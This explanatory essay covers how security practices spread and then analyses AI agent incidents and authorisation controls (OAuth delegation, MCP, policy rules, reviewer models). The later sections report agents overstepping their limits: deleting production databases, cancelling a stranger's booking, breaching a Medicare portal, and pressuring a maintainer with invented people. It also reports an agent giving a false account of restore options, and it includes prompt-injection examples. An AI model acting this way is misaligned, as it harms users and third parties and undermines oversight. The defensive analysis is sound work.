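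In October 2026 Google announced that Chrome now asks all users for permission before opening an unencrypted public site. The setting had been optional since 2022. Google waited to make it the default until it would interrupt few people. Pogorelec (2026), in *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt*, quotes early figures showing that nearly 95% of desktop users saw no warning in a given week. Google had also contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted visits and found that many could switch to encryption without much difficulty but had never given it any attention.

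Chrome makes an exception for private addresses such as 192.168.0.1, which many people use to set up a home router. Thousands of households use the same address, so no certificate authority can confirm who owns it or issue a certificate for it. Penalising connections to these addresses would annoy people without giving them anything they could fix.

Google can put the same pressure on the certificate authorities. Its *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) sets 15 March 2027 as the date when Chrome will stop trusting authorities' P-256 keys. Sites that depend on such a key will need a new certificate, or their visitors will see a full-page warning.

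### Databases without passwords

The databases MongoDB and Elasticsearch became popular with developers partly because they were quick to install. For years neither required a password unless its owner set one up, and early MongoDB installations also accepted connections from any address on the internet. The people whose records were stored in them had no say in these defaults, which fit Anderson's account of platforms that put developers' convenience first.

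In February 2015 three students at Saarland University in Germany found about 40,000 MongoDB databases open to anyone. In January 2017 attackers wiped more than 20,000 of them and left notes demanding payment, then turned to Elasticsearch, which had about 35,000 exposed servers at the time.

Some MongoDB installation packages had already been accepting connections only from the same machine by default since 2014, and version 3.6 extended this to all of them in late 2017. MongoDB still didn't require a password, so an owner who opened the database to the network without setting one was as exposed as before. Elasticsearch's maker made basic security features free in May 2019, but turned them on by default only with version 8, in February 2022.

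New defaults protect new installations, but not a server that someone set up in 2014 and never upgraded. In July 2020 an attacker left ransom notes on about 23,000 MongoDB databases, more than two years after the last change to the default. The security company Secureworks found similar notes in more than 1,200 Elasticsearch databases in 2022, a few months after version 8 came out. These counts show that many owners had never upgraded or had turned the protection off. They can't be used to measure how much the defaults helped, because they come from different searches and the later ones include only databases that attackers had reached.

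Twitter could stop accepting passwords, but nobody could cut off these servers in the same way. MongoDB's maker doesn't run its customers' machines, and old copies of the program keep working without the company's permission.

### A second step at login

Multi-factor login requires something besides a password, such as a code from a phone. Large platforms offered it free for years, but few users adopted it. In January 2018 a Google engineer, Grzegorz Milka, said that fewer than 10% of active Google accounts used it. Twitter reported that 2.3% of its active accounts used it in the second half of 2020.

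Two-step verification requires extra effort every time a user logs in, while the benefit is an attack that doesn't happen. Google got around this in 2021 by enrolling people automatically. It added more than 150 million accounts that year and later reported that break-ins among them had fallen by half. Google removed the need to opt in but did not make the step any easier.

GitHub had a stronger reason to require two-factor authentication. An attacker who takes over a programmer's account can slip malicious code into software that thousands of other people install, so the programmer bears the inconvenience while much of the protection goes to others. When GitHub announced in May 2022 that it would require two-factor authentication from everyone who contributed code, about 16.5% of its active users had it. Of the contributors who received the requirement in 2023, about 95% complied.

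Insurers could put pressure on companies that no platform controlled. Around 2021, after heavy losses to ransomware, many began asking applicants for cyber cover whether they used multi-factor login, and refusing or limiting cover if they didn't. But insurers usually rely on the applicant's own answers, so they may learn that an answer was wrong only after an attack. In July 2022, Travelers asked a US court to cancel its policy with International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack, saying the company had overstated its use of multi-factor login. The two sides agreed to void the policy.

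### DNSSEC: a benefit that depends on everyone else

The domain name system, or DNS, turns a name such as example.com into the numerical address of a server. In its original design, browsers could not tell a genuine answer from a forged one. DNSSEC adds digital signatures. The operator of the system's top level vouches for the key of .com, the operator of .com vouches for the key of example.com, and the operator of example.com uses that key to sign its address. The software that looks up the address can then check the whole chain.

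The owner of example.com gets nothing from signing unless visitors' software checks signatures, and checking does visitors little good unless the sites they visit have signed. Ozment and Schechter knew this in 2006, but they still expected a combination of government requirements, subsidies for software and bundling with other security tools to bring widespread adoption among those who would benefit, though they were less sure how long it would take.

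DNSSEC, which adds signatures to DNS records so that forgeries can be detected, spread slowly despite outside pressure. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky showed that forging DNS answers was much easier than most people had thought, and the US government ordered its agencies to sign their .gov names. The DNS root was signed by 2010. Yet fewer than 1% of .com names were signed in 2017, and only about 4% by 2023. Software makers had answered Kaminsky's attack with a simpler change that made forgery much harder. The spread of HTTPS probably weakened the case for signing further, since a browser sent to a forged address will usually detect that the certificate is wrong.

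Adopting a practice early could even harm the adopter. Lian, Rescorla and colleagues (2013) point out in *Measuring the Practical Impact of DNSSEC Deployment* that a site which signs its DNS records protects some visitors but becomes unreachable for others, whose lookup software mishandles signatures. A shop may well care more about losing even a few customers now than about preventing an attack it has never seen.

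Bundling DNSSEC with another use did not help it spread either. A standard called DANE, published in 2012, let sites use DNSSEC to vouch for their own encryption keys. Seven years later, Aas and colleagues found almost no servers using it and no major browser supporting it. Browser makers and site owners each had no reason to adopt it until the other did. Let's Encrypt avoided this problem because its certificates worked in existing browsers.

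A newer standard aims to make DNSSEC easier to set up by letting DNS operators turn it on automatically and securely. In October 2025, *Measuring the Deployment of DNSSEC Bootstrapping Using Authenticated Signals* (Misell, Steurer and colleagues, 2025) found only three operators using it. Those three applied it correctly to 99.9% of the names they managed, so the method seems to work.

DNSSEC has spread further where somebody paid for it. The registry for the Netherlands gave companies that sell .nl names a discount for each signed name, and more than half of all .nl names were eventually signed. The sellers could sign thousands of names at once and collect the discount without waiting for browsers to change, so they got an early benefit that DNSSEC otherwise lacks.

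### Conditions for a practice to spread

Four cases are too few to prove that any one condition is necessary, and each of the following has at least one awkward exception.

- People can see the harm. Firesheep embarrassed large websites into acting, but most of the growth in HTTPS came at least five years later. Kaminsky's attack was just as alarming to specialists, and most site owners still didn't adopt DNSSEC.
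- Adoption costs little money or effort. Let's Encrypt is the best evidence for this. Multi-factor login was already free, though, and most people ignored it until a company turned it on for them.
- A gatekeeper can refuse those who don't adopt. Chrome and GitHub both had this power, and the makers of self-hosted databases didn't. SSH spread without a gatekeeper because each organisation could decide for itself.
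- Outsiders can check who has adopted. A browser can tell at once whether a site uses HTTPS, whereas an insurer may have to trust a form. Anyone can also find an open database, which has often been more useful to attackers than to its owner's customers.
- The first adopter benefits without waiting for others. SSH offered this and DNSSEC mostly didn't. A password on a database protects its owner from the first day too, yet thousands of owners never set one, so the benefit may have to be something they notice before an attack.

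## What goes wrong when an agent can do more than its task needs?

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. Nobody had told it to delete anything. PocketOS was using Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent was working on a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system that companies keep separate from production, the live version that customers use.

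Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, and Railway, the company that hosted the database, both published accounts of what happened. They agree on most of it.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

By Crane's account, the agent ran into a mismatch in its login details and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files on Railway. It looked for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove custom domains, but the token also worked for deleting volumes in production. The agent sent Railway a single deletion request, and the deletion took nine seconds.

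Railway's API carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation, and the token wasn't limited to staging. Crane also reported that Railway kept the backups on the same volume as the data, so they were deleted too. The disruption lasted more than 30 hours, according to MITSMR Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*.

In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine with account-wide scope, the broadest Railway offers. The API checked that the token was valid and ran the request, as it would have for an automated script that deploys software.

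Railway had already built the protection that PocketOS needed, but only for people using its website. A person who deleted the same volume there would have had 48 hours to change their mind, whereas the deletion through the API ran immediately and couldn't be undone.

The two accounts differ on the backups. Abdelwahab says Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, even those who have not set up their own. The deletion request also made the backups look unavailable on the website, so Crane had good reason to think he had lost them. Railway later recovered the database and says PocketOS got all its data back.

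### What Railway changed

Railway made the API match the website. Every deletion is now delayed by 48 hours, and the customer can undo it until then. Railway also delays deleting the backups. It promised to review how customers choose a token's scope, because "the path of least resistance" had produced a token with more access than the work needed.

The right scope may not have existed, though Abdelwahab writes that it did and that Railway hadn't made it obvious. Railway's tokens can cover an account, a workspace, a project or one environment within a project, such as staging. These all limit where a token works, but the post mentions no way to limit what the token can do there. A token for managing the live site's domains would presumably have to work in production, where it might still have been able to delete the database. Railway does offer finer permissions through OAuth, but designed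 that route for outside apps acting on a user's behalf.

The post also recommends connecting agents through Railway's Model Context Protocol server, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed list of tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". That claim is too strong, because an agent that can read the files on a developer's computer can still find an old token there and call the API directly, as this one did.

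PocketOS could have prevented the loss by keeping the token somewhere the agent couldn't read, as could Cursor by requiring a person to approve the request. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* partly blames a decision to give the agent access to production. PocketOS did leave a powerful token where the agent could get it, but if Crane's account is right, this was more an oversight than a decision.

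The 48-hour delay is probably the strongest single measure, and it belonged to Railway, the service the agent acted on. It works whichever token the agent finds, and it doesn't depend on anyone predicting what an agent will do. It would also have protected a customer from a faulty script or a tired engineer's mistake. With it in place, PocketOS would at worst have been offline until somebody noticed and pressed undo.

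### Replit and the code freeze

An agent had deleted a production database in a similar way nine months earlier. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was trying out Replit, a platform where an agent builds the program a user describes. As Beatrice Nolan reported for Fortune in July 2025, Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning that nothing in the live system should change. The agent deleted the live database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

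Lemkin had told the agent not to proceed without his approval, but nothing enforced that instruction. The agent then told him that restoring the earlier version wouldn't work. He tried it anyway and got the data back.

Much of the coverage focused on the agent's explanation that it had "panicked". A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, particularly when the agent had just been wrong about the restore function, which was easy to check.

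An agent building a program needs a database for testing, but it doesn't need the one that holds real customer data. After Replit's agent deleted a production database, the company's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that this "should never be possible" and announced that the platform would automatically separate development databases from production ones. Replit also improved its restore function and began work on a mode that limits the agent to planning and chatting.

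The separation alone would have prevented the harm. Replit, as the tool maker, was responsible for it because it supplied both the agent and the database, and people use such a platform so that they don't have to arrange these things themselves. The same measure would not have been enough for PocketOS, which already kept staging apart from production. Its agent found a token that worked in both, so the separation has to cover credentials as well as data.

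### A stranger's place at the gym

On 10 August 2026, Cam Wilson and Rhiannon Hobbins of Australia's ABC News reported that a man they called Andrew had asked OpenClaw, an AI personal assistant, to book his gym classes. "I was just sitting on the couch thinking, 'Gee, this is a chore'," he told them, as quoted in Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*.

*AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces part of the ABC report. Within minutes, the agent found a way to book classes several weeks ahead, well beyond what the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent cancelled the first person's place on the list, described this as a test, and told Andrew he was now third. Alarmed, he asked it to put the other person back, but it couldn't.

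According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the booking service checked that users were allowed to make reservations, but not that the reservation they were cancelling was their own. This flaw is called broken object level authorization, and it tops OWASP's list of API risks. Any customer with some technical skill could have exploited it in an evening. Andrew did not know about the flaw and had not looked for it.

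Only the service could reliably have prevented this, by checking that the person cancelling the booking was its owner. The gym's software had a record of who owned each booking, which Andrew's software lacked. Giving the agent less access wouldn't have helped much, because an assistant that books classes also needs to cancel them, so permission to cancel bookings seems reasonable.

An approval prompt might also have worked. Commenting on the case the next day, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the government's cyber security agency, advised people to review and approve what their agents do, especially where other users may be affected. But the prompt would have needed to show that the booking was someone else's. The agent reported that it didn't know it could cancel other people's bookings until it tried, so a prompt might not have included this.

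Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) calls the original request innocuous. That is fair for booking a class, but asking to move up a queue is slightly different because somebody else has to move down. The stranger lost only a place on a waiting list, but an agent could do much more damage through the same flaw in a hospital's booking system.

### The Medicare portal

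In June 2026 OpenAI's research team asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicines. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a Medicare statistics portal run by another agency, Services Australia, and got in through a flaw.

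The agent obtained public and non-public files. OpenAI later told Services Australia by email that the agent had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, and had created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records or deleted anything. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the information "not particularly sensitive" (Associated Press, carried by the American network ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). He compared the agent's behaviour to climbing a low fence, and was more concerned that nobody had asked it to do so.

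Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia noticed the breach at the time. OpenAI had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing what it described as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff there first saw the message the following afternoon. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) quotes a security researcher, Ax Sharma, who concluded that other companies should assume they can't see what their agents are doing either, unless they monitor them while they run.

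Services Australia could have prevented this breach by finding and fixing the flaw, and it has since closed the portal and moved the data. But the agent had already tried one agency before it reached this one, and it might well have gone on to a third. A limit on OpenAI's side would have protected all of them. OpenAI both operated the agent and made the tool, so setting that limit was clearly its job.

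It is harder to say what the limit should have been. OpenAI couldn't have listed every website that might be useful for research into medicine spending, but it could have stopped the agent when sites refused it access. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), the agent was blocked repeatedly before it looked for other ways to get the data, so a rule that paused the run for a person to review would probably have stopped the agent at that point. However, most of those pauses would be false alarms, because many websites routinely block automated visitors.

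### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave seven models a hacking challenge on a simulated network and ran it 122 times. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records that in 10 of those runs the agents also took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations on the live internet, which was not part of the test.

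In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a publicly used open-source project and invented people to pressure the project's human maintainer, who refused to accept it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although it admits that several cases came close to causing it.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions across a total of 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

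| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The runs weren't independent of one another, so they don't show that Mythos 5 does this about a fifth of the time. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. AISI says most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity.

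The conditions were also unusual. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking so that it could measure the most the models could do. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear unsolvable without going beyond the intended task, but some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

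The agents needed the internet to download tools, and AISI gave them open access. Limiting them to the sites they needed would have prevented nearly all of this, and that was up to AISI as the operator. It already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. It had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models, and concedes that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

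Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, uses the AISI case to distinguish two kinds of failure. In a containment failure, an agent defeats the controls around it. In an authority failure, it uses access it already has to do things nobody meant to authorise. Bhushan counts the AISI case as an authority failure because the agents stayed inside their sandbox. Replit's agent seems to fit the same description.

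The gym and Medicare cases fit less well. Nobody had given either agent the access it used, and neither is reported to have broken out of a sandbox. Both found a flaw in someone else's system. Least privilege limits only the access that a company grants, so it does little to stop an agent from exploiting flaws in other organisations' systems.

### Who could have prevented it

The most useful measure was one for the service to take in the PocketOS and gym cases, for the tool maker at Replit, and for the operator in the other two. These judgements rely on hindsight, and the PocketOS one is reasonably open to dispute, because keeping the token away from the agent would have avoided even a brief outage.

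A service that checks ownership or delays deletions protects itself against every agent, including those whose owners have taken no precautions. An operator that limits its own agent protects every service the agent might reach, including the badly built ones. Neither can count on the other to take these measures. The gym couldn't know what software its customers would use, and Andrew couldn't inspect the gym's.

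The party that could have prevented the harm wasn't always the one that suffered it, a problem Anderson described in 2001. The gym's booking service left out a check, and a customer lost their place. The open-source maintainer had to fend off an agent that AISI had started. By contrast, Railway's own customer was complaining publicly about a lost database, and Railway changed the API within days.

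Railway and Replit could act quickly because they run the systems their customers use. Each could introduce a safer default for everyone at once, without a law or waiting for customers to upgrade. The maker of MongoDB couldn't do this for databases on other people's servers. But both companies acted only after a deletion had become news, and the Replit incident in July 2025 evidently didn't lead Railway to add a delay to its API before April 2026.

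### What these cases can't show

These incidents don't show how often agents cause harm. The public knows about PocketOS because Crane wrote about it, and about the gym because Andrew talked to reporters. A company that restores a deleted database from a backup has little reason to tell anyone.

The number of publicly known incidents depends on how often agents' owners disclose them, as well as on how often they happen. Suppose, for illustration, that agents make ten million tool calls a day and that one in a million does serious damage. That is about 3,650 harmful calls a year, and if owners publish 1% of them, about 36 become public. The public count would be the same if the true rate were a hundred times lower but owners published every case.

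Even a larger collection of incidents depends on what companies choose to disclose. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, compiled *Documented AI Agent Incidents* partly by having an AI agent search public documents. The search found 24 incidents, 21 from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. It is much more likely that Anthropic had published more detail than that its agents caused more trouble. Companies shared only two further incidents with METR, both anonymously.

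The number of known incidents also depends on when someone counts them. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company rated two of the new incidents as critical, but discovered and disclosed them only months after they happened. Anyone counting in July would have missed them, along with the Medicare breach. A rise in reported incidents over the autumn could mean that agents were behaving worse, or that OpenAI had started checking its old logs.

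*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that existing incident reporting doesn't capture enough to explain what went wrong, and that investigators need details such as the user's prompts. Better reports would help settle disagreements like the one over whether PocketOS chose to give its agent access to production. Companies would also have to publish how many tool calls their agents make when nothing goes wrong before anyone could calculate an incident rate.

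## How is an agent's action allowed or refused?

When the agent at PocketOS requested a deletion, Railway's API checked that the agent's token was valid and ran the request. A company can add several more checks before an agent's decision takes effect. Suppose a customer tells the online shop's support agent that a lamp arrived broken. The model looks up the order and writes a request to refund 40 pounds. Before the shop pays, other software can check whose authority the agent is using, compare the amount with a fixed limit, have a second model review the request or wait for a person to decide.

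### Whose authority the agent uses

Priya manages the shop's support desk. If the agent logs in to the payments service with her account, it can do everything she can, and the service will record the agent's refunds under her name.

A better token identifies both the agent and the person or system it acts for. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) explains how to do this with two existing OAuth fields, both of which a service must consider when it decides whether to allow a request. An IETF working group has since adopted the draft, but it isn't yet a standard.

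The customer with the broken lamp appears in neither field. She can ask for a refund, but only the shop has the authority to pay one. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) makes the general point that information can influence an agent's decision without granting it any authority. For example, the customer's message may supply the order number, but it can't raise the refund limit.

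One application may also run many agents, so the application's identity doesn't show which agent made a request. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a separate field for the agent, and a nested list when one agent or tool hands work to another. In his example, Alice authorises an agent to book a business trip. The request passes from her employer's systems to a travel company and then to that company's booking tool. The request is made on Alice's authority throughout, but the named actor changes. McGuinness leaves each company to decide whether a particular agent may act for Alice. An earlier proposal, the IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, would have named the agent when the user gave consent, but it has expired.

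Kasselman and colleagues also want credentials to expire soon, and they call fixed API keys an "antipattern" for identifying agents. Their strictest rule is that the language model must never have access to credentials. The host software holds the token and attaches it after the model writes its request, so planted text can't make the model reveal it. The rule is meant to prevent cases like PocketOS's, where the agent could read a powerful token in a file.

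A token can even cover a single transaction. The payments service could exchange the agent's general token for one that only allows a refund of 40 pounds on the lamp order. An attacker who found this token in a log couldn't use it to refund 400 pounds or anything else.

### Handing work to another agent

The support agent might ask a second agent to read the courier's tracking page. The second agent needs the parcel number but not permission to issue refunds, so its token should have a smaller scope than the first agent's. Ibrahim and Li argue that authority should narrow with every delegation. They find OAuth clumsy for this because each delegation needs another nested token, and a token's contents can't change once a server has issued it. They would instead keep a live record of who has delegated what to whom, and check it at each request. A delegation could then carry conditions, such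 as expiring after ten seconds or working only inside the company's network.

Narrowing each agent's permissions doesn't limit what several agents do together. As Wei and Xiong point out, two agents that may each make one purchase can make two between them. Similarly, two support agents with a 50-pound limit each could refund 100 pounds for one lamp. The shop needs a shared budget for both agents. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called Bounded Agents that keeps such budgets, but its guarantee assumes that the system decides on requests one at a time. If two refunds arrive together and the system checks both before updating the budget, both could pass even if their sum exceeds it.

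### What the Model Context Protocol requires

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the usual way to connect an agent to tools like these. The program that hosts the model, called the client, connects to servers that each offer some tools. A server might be a payments company's service, reached over the internet, or a small program on a developer's laptop. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced the current version in July and reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's developer kits.

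*Authorization* (2026), the access section of the Model Context Protocol specification, makes authorisation "OPTIONAL", so a server can offer its tools to anyone who connects and still comply. If a server reached over the web does support authorisation, it should follow a procedure based on OAuth 2.1.

Servers that follow this procedure must check that every token is valid and that the authorisation server issued it specifically for them. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server to pass a client's token to another service. If the shop's order server needs something from the payments service, it must obtain its own token for that service. Otherwise, a token stolen from one service could give access to others, and the payments service's records could name the wrong requester.

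The specification recommends but does not require that clients request only the scopes they need and that tokens be short-lived. An agent can start with a token for reading orders. If it then attempts a refund, the server refuses and names the missing scope, and the client requests a broader token. The server may base the required scope on the details of the request, so a payments server could require a special scope for refunds above 50 pounds. Servers are not required to do this, and Zhou and Zhang describe MCP's scopes as coarse.

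If the server doesn't name a scope at the outset, the client requests every scope the server lists. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* defends this, arguing that a general-purpose client can't know which scopes matter and that the user can still decide at the consent screen. The guide also warns servers against listing every scope they have, since a stolen token would then give access to everything those scopes cover. It describes relying on a token's scopes without any further check by the server as a common mistake.

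MCP's authorisation rules don't apply to servers that run on the user's own machine and communicate directly with the client. These servers take their credentials from the machine's settings and may have the same access as the client. The guide's main advice is to run them in a sandbox. A client that offers one-click installation must also show the exact command it will run and get the user's consent.

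The guide does address a flaw similar to the one at the gym. A server may give a customer an identifier for her shopping cart and expect it back with each request. The server must not treat the identifier as proof of identity, and it should tie the cart to the logged-in user.

### A rule for refunds

A policy check can apply the shop's 50-pound limit by reading the details of each tool call. For the support agent, the rules might be:

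```
ALLOW   look_up(order)          if the order is this customer's
ALLOW   reply(text)             to this customer only
ALLOW   refund(order, amount)   if the order is this customer's
                                and its refunds total £50 or less
PERSON  refund(order, amount)   if the order is this customer's
                                and its refunds total over £50
REFUSE  everything else
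```

Counting the total refunded on each order stops the agent from splitting a £400 refund into eight smaller ones. The customer's identity has to come from the shop's login system, because a model fooled by planted text could supply any name. The last line matters most because it means the shop doesn't have to think of every harmful request in advance.

These rules suit an agent with one narrow job. A general assistant might summarise emails in the morning and book a flight in the afternoon, and writing new rules by hand for each task would be tedious. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes them instead. In one example, a user asks an agent to do whatever Alice's email "TODOs for the week" says. At first the rules permit only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of the user's recent mail to be posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace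 messaging service. The model proposes new rules that also permit reading mail and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model tightens the rules so that the agent can send messages only to that account.

One of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. The agent tries to do so, but Progent blocks the call because no rule permits sending email.

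An attacker could also try to fool the model that writes the rules. Progent guards against this by treating new permissions differently from new restrictions. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that the rules *P* allow, an update from *P* to *P′* takes effect automatically only when

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

meaning that the new rules allow nothing the old ones blocked. Lowering a refund limit from 50 pounds to 40 passes this test, and raising it to 60 fails. A solver, which is ordinary mathematical software, makes the comparison, so persuasive text has no effect on it. Any update that adds a permission needs approval, which Shi and colleagues report was the case for 6% of updates in one set of tests. On that benchmark, Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%.

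*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hand-written rules are prone to errors and that automatic updates depend on a model filtering out malicious instructions. The second objection seems to concern a design without the solver, since the solver removes much of that dependence. But somebody still has to judge the expansions. In the Slack example, the legitimate request and the attacker's request for more access both arrived by email, and whoever approves them must tell them apart. Shi and colleagues also let a company approve all expansions automatically, which would remove the protection.

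Rules derived from an agent's plan can also match that plan exactly and still allow too much. In Wei and Xiong's example, an agent can draft a report from approved records either locally or by sending the records to an outside analysis service. If the agent plans to use the service, a rule that permits only what the plan needs still lets the agent disclose the records, even though drafting the report locally would have kept them inside.

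### Harm spread over several calls

A sequence of calls can be harmful even when each call is permitted. An office assistant may be allowed to read a private salary file to answer its user's question about pay, and to email a supplier as part of its job. If it reads the file and then emails the contents to the supplier, a rule that checks each call separately will allow both. Zhou and Zhang stress that permission to read a document need not include permission to send it.

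The company could forbid all outside email once the agent has opened a private file. This would stop the leak, along with a good deal of ordinary work. Tracking the flow of data is more precise. Software labels each piece of information with its source and the people who may receive it, and anything the agent produces inherits the restrictions of what went into it. If *R*(*a*) and *R*(*b*) are the permitted recipients of two documents, text based on both may go only to

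*R*(*a*) ∩ *R*(*b*),

the people on both lists. Before an email goes out, the check compares its recipient with the label.

Labels can also record whether a source is trusted. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes two systems that use these ideas. Fides enforces labels for secrecy and trustworthiness while the agent runs. CaMeL separates the steps of the agent's plan from the data it handles, and limits how outside data can influence the agent's behaviour. With this separation, a customer's message could supply an order number without adding a step such as "export the customer list".

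Surapani and colleagues describe the decision at each tool call as combining the history of who passed authority to the agent with the history of where the information behind the request came from. An email inbox is relevant to both because the agent needs permission to read it and an attacker can leave instructions in it.

Tracking data is much harder with a language model than with ordinary software, where a tool can follow a value from one memory location to the next. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains that models paraphrase, summarise and translate what they read, so a secret may remain after its original wording is gone. Untrusted text can also affect which tool the agent chooses without any of it appearing in the request. The paper's system, NeuroTaint, audits an agent's activity offline, which helps an investigator but doesn't stop the agent from sending an email.

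*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes software that checks an agent's calls before they take effect. It intercepts every call that would write to an outside destination or share data, then gives a checker all the records that may have fed into the message. The checker can compare the message with these records, so it can recognise a paraphrase or coded reference that a scan of the outgoing text alone would miss. However, the checker is a model working from a written prompt, so it can presumably misjudge a message.

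Cautious labelling has a drawback too. A support agent reads strangers' messages all day. If each message makes everything the agent writes afterwards untrusted, the agent will soon be unable to do anything without a person's help.

### Limiting what a command can reach

A rule about refund amounts works because the request includes a labelled amount. A command the agent writes itself has no such label, but a sandbox can limit its effects without interpreting it.

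Suppose the support agent writes a script to add up last month's refunds. The shop can run it in a sandbox that contains a single spreadsheet and has no network connection. If the script tries to upload the customer list, the upload will fail even if the agent has disguised it, because the script has no access to the list or the internet. Zhou and Zhang describe tools that apply similar limits elsewhere. AgentBound confines programs that act as MCP servers, and ceLLMate intercepts web requests from an agent's browser. Both can catch activity that a check on tool calls may miss.

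Many jobs need outside access, so developers don't put everything in a sandbox. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", since someone must configure each new capability and any network access weakens the isolation, as it did in AISI's tests. A sandbox also doesn't limit the size of a refund, because the payments service issues the refund on its own computers.

### A second model as reviewer

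Fixed rules can't determine whether a particular command fits what the user asked for. Users can judge this themselves, but Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, requires approval so often in its default setting that they stop paying close attention. In its auto mode, a reviewer model makes most of these decisions.

Some actions run without going to the reviewer. Tools that only read or search are on a fixed allow-list and run at once. Edits inside the project folder also run at once, because the developer can check them later through version control, which keeps earlier copies of the code. Auto mode keeps the user's standing permissions if they are narrow, such as permission to run a code formatter. It drops broad ones, such as permission to run any command, because they would let the most dangerous actions skip review. Shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools generally go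 to the reviewer.

The review has two stages. The model first gives a yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block the action if in doubt. This stage is fast and uses little compute, and most actions pass. If the model flags an action, it reasons through the same material before deciding. This slower stage removes most of the false alarms, but it also lets through a few dangerous actions that the first stage flagged.

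More than twenty default rules guide these judgements, covering actions such as sending internal data outside, turning off logs and searching for usable credentials. By default the reviewer trusts only the code repository that the user is working in, but a company can add its own servers. The reviewer also interprets permission narrowly, so a user who asks "can we fix this?" hasn't authorised whatever fix the agent chooses.

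Anthropic keeps the agent's explanations away from the reviewer, because an agent trying to delete something might argue persuasively that the user had already agreed. The reviewer sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, not the results of those calls, which is where planted text usually enters. If a file contains an instruction to post the project's passwords to a website "for validation", the reviewer sees an attempt to send secrets to an outside address that the user never mentioned, without the excuse. A separate filter scans the tool results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

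A drawback of this arrangement is that if the agent cancels "job abc123", the reviewer can't check whether the agent found that name in a search or made it up. The design would also be harder to copy for the refund agent, because in Claude Code the user is the person whose wishes count, while the shop's customers are strangers whose messages may contain an attack. The reviewer must read those messages to judge whether a refund is due, so the shop would have to instruct it to treat them as claims and to treat the shop's policy as the source of authority.

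When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, auto mode stops the agent and asks a person what to do. If nobody is available, it ends the session. These limits count only the reviewer's refusals, so they wouldn't necessarily have stopped OpenAI's agent in the Medicare case, where the refusals came from outside websites.

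Auto mode also reviews a task before the main agent passes it to a sub-agent. The main agent's instructions look like a user's to the sub-agent's reviewer, so without this check, a task that no person requested could appear authorised. When the sub-agent returns its results, the reviewer examines the sub-agent's actions again and attaches a warning if something looks wrong.

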